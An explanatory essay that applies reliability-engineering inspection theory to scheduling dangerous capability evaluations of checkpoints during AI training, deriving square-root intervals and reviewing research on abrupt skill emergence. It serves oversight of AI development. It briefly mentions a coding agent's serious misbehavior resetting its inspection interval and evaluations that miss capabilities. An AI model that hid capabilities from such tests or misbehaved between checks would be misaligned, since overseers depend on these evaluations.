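# Reliability inspection scheduling applied to AI capability evaluations during training

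## Hidden failures, inspections and capability evaluations

Inspection scheduling is a branch of reliability engineering, the study of how and when equipment breaks. It is used to decide when to inspect equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Developers of large AI models face a similar problem. A model gains abilities during training, some of which could be dangerous, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the developer discovers them mostly by testing. Because testing takes time and money, the developer has to choose when to test during training. Inspection theory offers a way to calculate those times, provided that its assumptions also hold for AI models.

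### Failures that nobody sees

Engineers call a failure hidden if it goes unnoticed until the equipment is needed or tested. The standard example is a hospital's standby generator, which sits idle until the mains fail. It can break in March and nobody will know until a power cut in June, unless a technician tests it first. The chapter *Inspection Policies* in Toshio Nakagawa's textbook on maintenance theory also gives the example of missiles, which spend most of their lives in storage while some of their parts deteriorate.

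More frequent inspections shorten the time a failure stays hidden, but they also raise the total cost of inspection. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes this trade-off and says the best policy is the one with the lowest expected sum of inspection costs and the costs of undetected downtime.

Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, calculates how often to check a standby generator. A check costs $3 and a repair $30. On average, the power fails six times a year and a generator lasts 2,000 hours. If a power cut while the generator is broken costs $150, the cheapest policy is to check it every 594 hours, or roughly 25 days. If the loss is $350, the interval drops to 318 hours, or about 13 days. The loss occurs only when the power fails, but at six power cuts a year, a $350 loss averages about $5.75 for each day the failure goes undetected. Most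 inspection models use a daily expected loss of this kind.

The theory dates from the early 1960s. Derman's "On minimax surveillance schedules" (1961) assumes that the engineer knows nothing about when the failure will come, and finds the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost (a minimax schedule). "Optimum Checking Procedures" (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963), the source of the standard model, assumes that the engineer knows the probability of failure by any given date, and shows how to compute the schedule with the lowest expected cost. Roeloffs's "Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information" (1963) covers the case in between, where the engineer knows a single percentile of the failure distribution, such as the age by which a tenth of units have failed. Keller's "Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure" later made the problem easier to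 solve by treating checks as so frequent that they form a continuous density, a number of checks per unit of time.

### What happens during a training run

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The first stage is pretraining, in which the training software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, has it predict each next fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights after every batch to improve its predictions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing code that must pass a set of checks, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

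Developers do not program particular abilities into a model during training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) notes that new models often display capabilities their developers did not foresee, and that a developer could unintentionally train a model skilled in deception, cyber offense or weapons design. It calls the tests meant to find such skills "dangerous capability evaluations".

During the run the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at least so that a hardware crash does not destroy weeks of work. Evaluators test these checkpoints. A capability evaluation is a set of tests of what a model can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous capability evaluation as an assessment of whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a level of capability that enables severe harm. Evaluators measure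 performance on proxy tasks, partly because the thresholds are rather abstract and partly because running the real task from end to end can be too expensive or unethical. The same paper says that evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice", so developers have to schedule them.

What a model can do also depends on how people use it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that improve performance after pretraining, such as fine-tuning (a further, smaller round of training), access to tools, and better prompts. It says nobody yet understands how much these techniques will improve performance. An evaluator who types in a bare question may therefore see far less than the model can do. Elicitation means using such techniques to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluations are scheduled to detect a crossing, the moment in training when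 a model first has a specified dangerous capability. It makes most sense to define a crossing by what the model can do under good elicitation, because otherwise the crossing would move each time somebody wrote a better prompt.

Training progress can be measured in days, but compute, the number of arithmetic operations the run has used, tracks it better because a run can speed up or stall. Effective compute also adjusts for better algorithms and data. *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023), a short proposal to test more often as a run uses more compute, cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. On that estimate, the same chips running for the same number of days would provide twice the effective compute nine months later.

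### How the two problems line up

| Reliability engineering | AI training | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure | Crossing: the model first has a specified dangerous capability | none |
| Failure rate | Hazard rate: the chance per day, or per unit of compute, that the crossing happens now, given that it has not happened yet | λ |
| Inspection | Capability evaluation of a checkpoint; its cost includes compute, staff time and delay | c, per round of evaluation |
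| Downtime from failure to detection | Days on which the model has the capability and nobody knows | v, the expected loss per day |
| Time between inspections | Interval between evaluations, in days or in compute | τ |
| Inspection that overlooks a failure | Evaluation that does not detect a capability the model has | β, the chance of a miss |
| Repair or replacement | A pause, stricter safeguards, or a return to an earlier checkpoint | none |

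Crossing a capability threshold can be treated as a "failure" even though nothing has broken and the model has got better at something. The calculation only needs an event that happens at an unknown time, that nobody sees, and that does more harm the longer it goes undetected.

The letters c and v come from *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed*, which studies a variant that may fit AI rather well. In this variant, a failed system eventually shows symptoms, and inspection is a way to detect the failure sooner. Similarly, a dangerous capability that no evaluation catches can come to light in an incident.

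### What the 1963 model assumes

Kaio and Osaki restate the model of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan in a form that makes its assumptions easy to list.

- There is one unit, and it has one way to fail.
- The engineer knows the lifetime distribution F(t), the probability that the unit has failed by time t.
- Only an inspection reveals a failure, and the engineer fixes the inspection times in advance.
- Each inspection is perfect and takes no time.
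- Inspecting does not wear out or damage the unit.
- The loss is proportional to the time between the failure and its detection.
- There is no end date. The process runs until an inspection finds the failure, and then it stops.

Under these assumptions the cost of any one history is easy to write down. Call the inspection times t₁, t₂ and so on. If the failure comes at time t, after inspection k and before inspection k + 1, then the engineer pays for k + 1 inspections and for the wait until the last of them:

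cost = c(k + 1) + v(tₖ₊₁ − t)

Averaging this over F(t) gives the expected cost of a schedule, and the optimal schedule is the one that makes the average smallest.

Some items on the list carry over to AI easily. A test that finds nothing does not set training back, and the 1963 model, unlike some later ones, does not include the assumption that a check makes the unit as good as new. Nakagawa made this assumption in the first version of his generator model, then dropped it as implausible in practice. The intervals of 594 and 318 hours come from the revised version. Stopping at detection also suits AI, at least as a first approximation, because the developer's next decision is of a different kind.

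The assumption that the lifetime distribution is known is much harder to justify. A manufacturer can run a hundred identical generators until they break and estimate F(t) from the results, but developers have no comparable sample of training runs for the next frontier model. The assumption of perfect inspection is also doubtful. Open Philanthropy calls the science of capability evaluation underdeveloped, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of how tests underestimate a system's true level of danger. Developers also test for several capabilities, each of which crosses its threshold separately, and a training run has an end date, unlike a generator's wait for a power cut.

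### An illustrative run

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and uses the same amount of compute every day. The developer estimates a 20% chance that the model crosses a specified dangerous threshold during the run. One round of evaluation costs c = $0.5 million, and each day that the capability goes undetected has an expected cost of v = $10 million. These numbers are illustrative and no developer has published them, so the results calculated from them illustrate the method and are not recommendations for real laboratories.

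If the hazard rate is constant, a 20% chance over 100 days means λ ≈ 0.0022 per day. Since compute per day is also constant, λ is about 0.0022 per hundredth of the run's compute.

Suppose the developer tests every 10 days and the crossing comes on day 33. The test on day 40 finds it seven days late, and the total cost of four evaluations and seven days of loss is $72 million. With a test every five days, the one on day 35 finds it two days late, and the total cost is $23.5 million. But four runs in five have no crossing, and in those runs testing every five days costs $10 million for twenty evaluations, compared with $5 million for ten evaluations on the 10-day schedule. The best interval depends on λ, c and v together.

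The measure used to space evaluations matters even in a run this simple. Evaluations every 10 days are also evenly spaced in compute. Evaluating each time the compute used so far doubles would put evaluations on days 25, 50 and 100, with none between days 50 and 100.

### Old checkpoints and spare copies

Evaluators of AI have two advantages that a maintenance engineer would envy. One is that they can inspect the past. If a generator is dead on Tuesday, nobody can go back and test it as it was on Sunday. A developer who keeps every day's checkpoint can do just that. In the run above, the test on day 30 found nothing and the test on day 40 found the capability, which leaves ten possible days for the crossing. Testing a checkpoint from the middle of the gap, and then from the middle of whichever half remains, settles the day in at most four further evaluations, or $2 million. (This relies on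 accurate tests, and on the capability not fading again once the model has it, which is plausible for a short gap but not certain.)

A developer who works out when a crossing happened learns which checkpoint is the latest safe one to return to and how long the exposure lasted. The date also adds a data point about λ, of which there are very few. It does not undo the seven days in which the crossing went undetected. Old checkpoints can also be retested when elicitation improves. For example, an evaluator who develops a stronger prompting method in month four can apply it to the weights from month two.

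The other advantage is that a copy can be tested on separate machines while training continues. *Inspection Policies* notes that some inspection models have to allow for a unit being out of service during its own check, but a training run need not stop. However, the result describes the saved checkpoint, and the model in training has changed since then. If a round of evaluation takes three days, the developer learns of every crossing three days later than with an instantaneous test. At $10 million a day, the delay adds $30 million to the loss from each crossing. Pausing the run for the test would prevent further progress in the meantime, but the cost of idle hardware would then have to be included in c.

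### Who has joined the two fields

As of early October 2026, no published work appears to apply an inspection model to deciding when to test checkpoints for dangerous capabilities during training.

The nearest result is in *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a study of a deployed AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its recordings between March and August 2026. Zhang and Esposito use the economics of control charts, which factories use to detect when a process has gone out of adjustment, to work out how long a firm should wait between batches of evaluation when the agent's reliability drifts. In the simplest case the best interval is √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of a batch, q is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ is the weight of the loss from acting on a stale estimate. They also estimate from their data that an evaluation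 stays informative for about five weeks, but warn that this figure is imprecise and rests on a few sudden changes. Their agent can get better or worse from week to week, and engineers keep repairing it. During training, however, a model crosses a capability threshold once, and the developer wants to know when. The square-root form still applies to scheduling capability evaluations, but the quantities inside it are different.

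Two other papers schedule checks on an agent while it works. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) adapts inspection models for railway tracks and factories to decide how often a user should confirm an agent's steps, replacing monetary costs with the user's annoyance and recovery effort. *Cadence* (2026) sets the number of steps between inspections of a coding agent. The interval grows by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, after each inspection that calls for only light advice, and resets to its starting value after serious misbehavior.

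*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) covers "inspection design" for multi-stage operations and deep reasoning. It proves that evenly spaced checkpoints are minimax-optimal when every stage blurs the evidence equally. These checkpoints are places in a production line or a chain of reasoning where somebody checks whether the work so far is sound, not saved copies of a model's weights. The result is therefore relevant to choosing which reasoning steps to supervise, but not to deciding when to test a model during training.

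Broader attempts to apply reliability engineering to AI do not address how to set the inspection interval. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply failure-mode analysis, accelerated testing, field monitoring and reliability growth models, mostly to deployed systems. They say that evidence about a system expires when its model, data or tools change, which gives a reason to retest but does not set a schedule. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes its measures of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry.

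People who write about AI oversight have also considered how often to run evaluations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing at intervals across a system's life, for example when a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for evaluation frequency because the company promised evaluations on an "ongoing basis" without specifics, and called for a frequency in both fixed time and effective compute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside reviews of AI developers, argues that the right interval depends on how quickly the systems change and how costly the reviews are. An inspection model needs both of those inputs and a third that is missing from that list, the loss from finding out late.

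## Calculating a schedule from the hazard rate and the costs

### The square-root rule

The schedule is easiest to calculate when the hazard rate λ is constant throughout the run. No day is then more urgent to inspect than any other, so the evaluations should be evenly spaced, and the developer only has to choose the interval τ.

Two costs depend on that choice. One evaluation every τ days costs c/τ per day. A crossing is about equally likely to come at any point between two evaluations, so on average it comes halfway and stays undetected for τ/2 days, at a loss of vτ/2. Since each day brings a chance λ of such a crossing, the total is

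cost per day = c/τ + λvτ/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative −c/τ² + λv/2 to zero gives the best interval:

τ* = √(2c/(λv))

At τ* the two terms are equal, so the developer spends exactly as much on evaluations as it expects to lose through late detection.

In the illustrative run, λ ≈ 0.00223 per day, c is $0.5 million and v is $10 million per day. The best interval is √(1/0.0223), or about 6.7 days. In practice, this means 15 evaluations, with the last on the final checkpoint. The expected cost of the whole run is $13.5 million, compared with $14.0 million for testing every 5 days and $14.6 million for testing every 10 days. These figures assume that the evaluations stop once one of them finds the capability.

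The assumption that crossings come halfway through the interval on average is slightly wrong. A model can only cross once, so crossings are a little more common early in an interval than late in it. Nakagawa's chapter *Inspection Policies* gives the exact condition for the best interval:

e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ = λc/v

Replacing the exponential with the first three terms of its series, 1 + λτ + (λτ)²/2, turns this into the square-root rule. In the illustrative run, the exact interval is 6.68 days, about 24 minutes shorter than the approximate one. The approximation gets worse as a crossing within a single interval becomes more likely, but it overstates the best interval by only about 5% even when that chance is 26%.

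Because of the square root, the interval is not very sensitive to its inputs. If the loss per day rose a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion, the interval would shrink only tenfold, to about 16 hours, and the run would need about 150 evaluations at a total cost of $75 million. Quadrupling the cost of each round of evaluation would double the interval.

The rule extends to several capabilities if each evaluation round covers all of them. Each capability has its own λ and v, and the sum of the products λv replaces the single product in the formula. Three capabilities with the same λ and v as the one above would shorten the interval by a factor of √3, to 3.9 days.

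If the developer can run rounds in parallel, a delay in getting results does not change the interval. A three-day delay adds λv × 3, or about $67,000, to the cost of each day of training, whatever the value of τ. Spacing the evaluations 6.7 days apart adds about $75,000 per day. Getting results in one day instead of three would save about $45,000 per day without extra evaluations.

### The same formula elsewhere in AI

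AI developers already use the square-root rule to decide how often to save checkpoints. Hardware failures interrupt large training runs, and each interruption destroys the work done since the last save. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the language model Ling-1T, adds the time spent on saving to the training time lost in failures. The interval that minimizes this total is √(2880C/F) minutes, where C is the number of minutes a save takes and F is the number of failures per day. Ling-1T's developers set the interval at 48 minutes, which would be optimal if, for example, each save took 48 seconds and the run failed once a day.

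People notice a hardware failure immediately, and the loss is, on average, the half-interval of work before it. A crossing is hidden at first, so the loss comes from the half-interval after it, but the algebra is the same.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), on a cluster of 504 processors used to train a large language model, treats the rule only as a reference point. The rule assumes that failures are equally likely at all times, but operators on this cluster often stopped a run just after a save and lost as little as three minutes, while unexpected failures wasted two to three hours. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, which is enough to estimate at least a rough failure rate, whereas a training run can cross a given threshold at most once.

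The 2 in the formula depends on how much is lost through late detection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives a square-root rule for how often to verify the work of an AI agent that can make silent errors. Its rule has no 2 because an error anywhere in a block of steps spoils the whole block, so the loss is the whole interval instead of half. The cost per day becomes c/τ + λvτ, and the best interval becomes √(c/(λv)).

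An AI developer could face either kind of loss, or both. Suppose that a day of training is worth $2 million, on top of the $10 million loss for each day a crossing goes undetected. If the developer responds to a crossing by going back to the last checkpoint that passed its evaluation, it loses a whole interval of training and should test every 5.7 days. If it instead searches the saved checkpoints for the latest safe one, it loses half an interval on average and can test every 6.1 days.

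### What a wrong interval costs

Nobody will get τ* exactly right, because nobody knows λ, c and v exactly. Fortunately, the cost curve is flat near its minimum. If the actual interval is r times the best one, then the cost per day is

½(r + 1/r) × the minimum cost

An interval that is twice or half as long as it should be raises the cost by 25%. An error of a factor of 1.5 raises it by about 8%, and a factor of three by 67%. A factor of ten makes the schedule five times as expensive as the best one.

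Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, works through an example that shows how flat the curve is. A machine earns $1,000 a day and has a 1% chance of failing on any day. An inspection costs $100 and a repair $5,000. The best interval is 4.66 days, which yields a profit of $906 a day. Inspecting every 10 days yields $894 and inspecting every day yields $845. These differences look even smaller than the formula suggests because most of the profit does not depend on inspection. If every failure were noticed immediately and at no cost, the machine would earn $950 a day. Compared with that, the best schedule loses $44 a day and the 10-day schedule loses $56, about 1.3 times as much. This is close to what the formula gives for an interval 2.1 times as long as the best one.

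Errors in the inputs matter even less, because the interval depends on their square root. A developer whose estimate of λ is four times too high will test twice as often as it should, and its total cost will be 25% higher than necessary.

Retailers rely on the same property. *Inspection Policies* notes that the square-root rule has the same form as the economic order quantity, a formula for how much stock to order at a time. *The Economic Order-Quantity (EOQ) Model* (Schwarz, 2008) explains that larger orders mean fewer deliveries to pay for but more goods in storage. The cost of placing an order corresponds to c, the cost of storage to v, and demand to λ. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* proves that the extra cost of not knowing the inputs grows only as the fourth root of the uncertainty in them.

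Suppose the developer knows only that the chance of a crossing during the 100-day run is between 2% and 89%. That range corresponds to values of λ from 0.00022 to 0.022 per day, a factor of 100. The developer plans for the geometric mean, 0.0022, and tests every 6.7 days as before. In the worst case, λ is ten times higher or lower than planned, and the interval is wrong by a factor of √10, the fourth root of 100. The cost is then 74% above the minimum, which is a lot of money but a small penalty given how uncertain λ was.

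However, testing too often and testing too rarely are equally expensive only if v is right. A developer that tests at half the right interval overspends on evaluations, and the excess appears in its own accounts. If the interval is twice what it should be, the average crossing goes undetected for 6.7 days instead of 3.3, and the cost falls on whoever bears the risk. So anyone who suspects that a developer has set v too low has a reason to prefer the shorter interval.

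### When the hazard rate changes

The hazard rate may well rise or fall during a run, and then evenly spaced evaluations are no longer the best choice. The 1963 model of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan covers this more general problem. Let f(t) be the rate at which F(t), the chance of a crossing by time t, rises. If the evaluations take place at times t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0, the expected cost is

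C = Σ ∫ [c(i + 1) + v(tᵢ₊₁ − t)] f(t) dt

where the i-th integral runs from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁ and the sum starts at i = 0. The expression in brackets is the cost of a single history, as in the previous section.

Moving any one evaluation slightly earlier or later cannot improve the best schedule. Suppose the developer postpones evaluation i by a short time dt.

- Crossings that came between evaluations i − 1 and i now wait dt longer. The expected extra loss is v[F(tᵢ) − F(tᵢ₋₁)]dt.
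- Crossings that come during dt itself, which have probability f(tᵢ)dt, are now in time for evaluation i and need not wait for the next one. Each of them saves the cost of one evaluation and a wait of tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ, so the expected saving is f(tᵢ)[c + v(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)]dt.

On the best schedule the loss and the saving are equal. Rearranging gives the recurrence that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan found:

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = [F(tᵢ) − F(tᵢ₋₁)]/f(tᵢ) − c/v

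Starting from the first evaluation time, the recurrence gives each later one in turn. When the hazard rate is constant and the gaps are equal, it reduces to the exact condition stated earlier.

The engineer has to find the first inspection time, t₁, by trial and error. The first guess is the t₁ at which the expected loss before the first inspection equals the cost of one inspection, c = v∫F(t)dt from 0 to t₁. The engineer then computes the later times. If any gap is longer than the one before it, t₁ was too late, and the engineer lowers it. If any gap is negative, t₁ was too early, and the engineer raises it. The engineer repeats this until the times are accurate enough.

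This procedure works only for lifetime distributions in which the ratio f(t + Δ)/f(t) falls as t increases, for any fixed step Δ. These distributions have a rising hazard rate, and the optimal gaps get shorter over time. A Weibull distribution with a rising hazard rate, a common model of wear, meets this condition, but a distribution in which the crossing becomes less likely as the run goes on does not.

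The search is also sensitive to the time of the first inspection, since a small change in it can greatly change the later ones. Kaio and Osaki's *Inspection Policies* gives an example with a gamma-distributed lifetime (shape 2, mean 200), an inspection cost of 20 and a loss of 1 per unit of time. Two of the schedules the algorithm produced have their first inspections at 122.889 and 122.941, but their fourteenth at 898 and 963. Their expected costs differ by only about 0.1%, because hardly any unit survives long enough to need a fourteenth inspection.

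### Keller's shortcut

In *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, Keller avoided the search altogether by working with n(t), the density of checks, in place of a list of inspection times. If n(t) changes slowly, the gap between inspections near t is 1/n(t) and a failure waits half of that on average. The cost per unit of time is then c·n(t) + vλ(t)/(2n(t)), which is the constant-hazard formula with 1/n(t) in place of τ. Minimizing it separately at each moment gives

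n(t) = √(vλ(t)/(2c))

The developer applies the square-root rule to the hazard rate at each point in the run. To turn the resulting density into dates, the developer adds it up from the start of the run and schedules an evaluation each time the total reaches the next whole number.

Keller's shortcut is least accurate early on, when the gaps are long and the hazard can change a lot between inspections. *Inspection Policies* compares methods for a Weibull lifetime whose hazard rises in proportion to time. The exact algorithm places the first inspection at hour 205.6 and Keller's method at hour 177.8, about 14% too early. By the fourteenth inspection, the two times differ by less than 1% (1,025.6 and 1,033.1 hours).

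Kaio and Osaki compared the cost of the optimal schedule with the costs of three approximations for the gamma lifetime described above. Their own approximation uses Keller's density. Munford and Shahani choose the inspection times so that a unit still working at one inspection always has the same probability of failing before the next. Nakagawa and Yasui fix a late inspection time and work backwards through the recurrence.

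| Method | First inspection | Expected cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (optimum) | 122.9 | 95.11 | none |
| Nakagawa and Yasui | 126.2 | 95.13 | 0.03% |
| Munford and Shahani | 130.7 | 95.39 | 0.3% |
| Kaio and Osaki | 113.9 | 95.54 | 0.5% |

All four costs lie within half a percent of each other, even though the first inspection times differ by up to 15%. Kaio and Osaki conclude that engineers should use whichever method is convenient, and recommend the density method because it is quick and works for any distribution. *Two optimization models of the optimum inspection problem* (2005) proposes two more methods and describes them as relatively accurate, robust and simple to compute.

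For AI evaluations, the choice between these methods hardly matters, because an error of half a percent is trivial compared with the uncertainty about λ. The density method also works when the hazard rate is falling, whereas the 1963 algorithm does not.

### Days, compute and the logarithm of compute

To use the density method, a developer has to specify how the hazard rate changes during the run, which depends on what drives the crossing. The crossing might be equally likely on each day of training or during each doubling of compute, and these two assumptions lead to very different schedules.

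With a constant hazard per day, the density is constant and the gaps are equal.

If the hazard rises during the run, the evaluations should get closer together towards the end. In a Weibull model, the hazard is proportional to t^(b−1), where the shape parameter b is greater than 1 if the hazard rises. The density of evaluations is then proportional to t^((b−1)/2), and integrating it puts the i-th evaluation at a time proportional to i^(2/(b+1)). For b = 2 and the same 20% chance of a crossing in 100 days, the run needs 14 evaluations. The first three come on days 17, 27 and 36, and the last two are only five days apart. This schedule costs only about 6% less than one with equal gaps.

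Hillebrandt's proposal to test more often as a run uses more compute has the same effect. In this model, it is right if either the hazard rate (λ) or the loss per day (v) rises during the run, because the formula uses their product.

A constant hazard per unit of log compute means that the crossing, if it has not already happened, is equally likely during every doubling of compute. The run uses the same amount of compute every day, so each doubling takes twice as many days as the one before, and the hazard per day falls in proportion to 1/t. If the loss is still $10 million per day, the density of evaluations is proportional to 1/√t and the evaluation times are proportional to i², or 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. This is the Weibull result with b = 0. The gaps between evaluations get longer, but they grow more slowly than total compute. By the tenth evaluation, total compute is only about 20% higher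 at each evaluation than at the one before.

Geometric spacing, such as an evaluation at every fourfold increase in compute, also requires assuming that the loss accrues per unit of log compute. The hazard and the loss are then both constant on the logarithmic scale, so the square-root rule gives equal steps in log compute, which are equal multiples of compute.

A developer who measures λ and v in days will arrive at the same evaluation dates as one who measures both in log compute. It is a mistake to convert only one of them, for instance by reasoning that capabilities arrive with each doubling of compute and spacing the evaluations by doublings, when the harm from an undetected capability still accumulates by the day.

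The table shows how expensive that mistake is by comparing the expected cost of three schedules for the illustrative run. Both columns use a loss of $10 million per day and a 20% chance of a crossing. The right-hand column has a hazard of 1/t, which has no finite total if it starts at zero, so the calculation treats the end of day 1 as the first moment a crossing is possible. The square-law schedule therefore spaces the square roots of its dates evenly from that moment.

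| Schedule | Constant hazard per day | Constant hazard per unit of log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 evaluations, evenly spaced | $13.5 million | $13.6 million |
| 13 evaluations by the square law (days 3, 6, 9, 14, 20, 27, 34, 43, 52, 63, 74, 87, 100) | $15.1 million | $11.2 million |
| 4 evaluations, at each fourfold increase and at the end (days 4, 16, 64, 100) | $39.8 million | $27.7 million |

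The fourfold rule does badly in both columns, even the one that seems to favor it. Its evaluations cost less than $2 million, but a crossing on day 17 is not detected until day 64. Testing at each doubling from day 1 would reduce the cost in the right-hand column from $27.7 million to $16.7 million, still about 50% more than under the square law.

Even spacing gives almost the same expected loss in both columns. When the gaps are equal, a crossing goes undetected for about half a gap on average, whenever it happens, so the expected loss depends on the total chance of a crossing and hardly at all on its timing. Equal gaps in days are therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has a rough idea of that chance but no idea how it is spread over the run.

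Geometric spacing is right within a single run only if the loss per day falls in proportion to 1/t, so that an undetected capability does one-fortieth as much harm per day on day 80 as on day 2. There is no obvious reason to expect this. The loss per day may even rise, because more staff and internal tools are likely to be using the model by day 80.

Geometric spacing makes more sense across a series of models. If a developer's largest training runs grow fourfold every year, log compute rises steadily with time, so a fixed loss per day is also a fixed loss per unit of log compute. Evaluating at every fourfold increase then means evaluating once a year. Whether a year is the right interval still depends on λ, c and v.

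## Scheduling when the chance of a capability jump is unknown

All the schedules calculated so far depend on the hazard rate, λ, and the illustrative run assumes a 20% chance of a crossing. A real developer would need its own estimate, and could look for one in research on how skills appear during training, trends across released models, or its own past runs. These sources contain a good deal of information about what a crossing looks like, but none provides a usable λ(t). The developer could instead calculate the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost, which doesn't require λ. In the illustrative run, that schedule needs 63 evaluations in 100 days.

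### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, are absent from small language models and appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this abruptness was an illusion caused by harsh scoring. For example, an answer might count as correct only if all ten of its words are right. A steady rise in accuracy on each word from 70% to 95% would then raise the score on whole answers from 3% to 60%, making gradual improvement look sudden.

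This objection matters less for scheduling than one might expect. Many dangerous tasks really are all-or-nothing, since a cyberattack that stalls halfway may do little damage. A model could therefore cross a threshold suddenly even if every underlying skill improved smoothly. (Whether finer measurements can give advance warning is a separate question, for a later section.)

The dispute was also about models of different sizes, but an evaluation schedule depends on how capabilities change during a single training run. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examined this.

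### How abruptly skills appear during pretraining

The most direct evidence comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of small open models with published checkpoints from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, the numbers from which the software generates a model's initial weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tasks were elementary, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

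The probability that a model gave the right answer stayed close to zero for much of the run and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied by seed. Larger models learned earlier on average. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models never did. Harsh scoring cannot explain the jumps, because Baherwani and colleagues measured a probability, which can take any value between zero and one.

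They found each jump with the halving search described earlier for dating a crossing, which works only if a model keeps a skill once it has it. They checked that assumption, and it held. They also traced the jumps to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. When they copied a few attention patterns from the checkpoint after a jump into the checkpoint before it, most of the missing performance returned, so the earlier checkpoint already had much of what the skill required.

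One checkpoint interval is 1/143 of the run, or about 17 hours in the illustrative 100-day run. If a dangerous capability appeared as quickly, a developer testing every 6.7 days would rarely test while it was emerging. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and most of the results come from a single prompt per task. The probabilities for different prompts on the same task jumped at different times. A capability evaluation averages over many tasks, so its score would probably rise more gradually than the probability for any one prompt.

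Whether a change counts as abrupt also depends on the scale used to measure training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a grammar test. Accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The full run used 286 billion tokens, so the improvement took place within the first 1.4% of training. The same improvement was gradual when measured in doublings of compute, because it was spread over five of them.

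The order in which skills appear is more regular than their timing. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks at about 20 checkpoints each. It recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The resulting orders had an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came early and multi-step arithmetic came late, and tasks that combined several skills usually came after the skills they combined. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) also found that models learned grammar in a fixed order across training runs. Within the first 100 steps, they learned which verbs take an object, but they learned relative clauses only after step 1,000.

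A fixed order helps a developer choose which skills to watch, but it does not show when each skill will appear. In the data from Liu and colleagues, the same skill still appeared at different points in different models.

### Sudden in each run, smooth across many

Random seeds also help to explain the dispute over emergence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not. As the models grew, the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually.

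Zhao and colleagues found the same split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers with 80 different seeds and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies could not answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 succeeded. The split at 10% remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

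Similarly, a single generator works until it breaks, but the proportion of broken generators in a large population rises smoothly with age. The lifetime distribution F(t) describes the population, so a hazard rate can sensibly describe crossings even if every crossing is sudden. However, estimating the hazard rate takes many training runs with different seeds, and nobody trains a frontier model 80 times.

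### Reinforcement learning

The later stage of training can produce sharp jumps too. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded partial solutions, then only complete ones. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the model's solutions were complete. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%. In a second experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the success rate stayed near zero until around step 200, then jumped to about 70%.

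The timing of the jump depended heavily on the training recipe. Adding the model's earlier successes back into training made the jump happen earlier. Practice on one set of related puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, while practice on another set of similar difficulty led to no progress. On one harder set, the model never found a complete solution. These results from Sun and colleagues give a developer reason to distrust any estimate of λ made before a change of recipe.

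Some learning in this stage is gradual. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) sorts training problems by how the model's reward on them changes. Models master the easy problems early. They learn some of the initially hard problems smoothly but never improve on others, even though they occasionally solve them and receive a reward.

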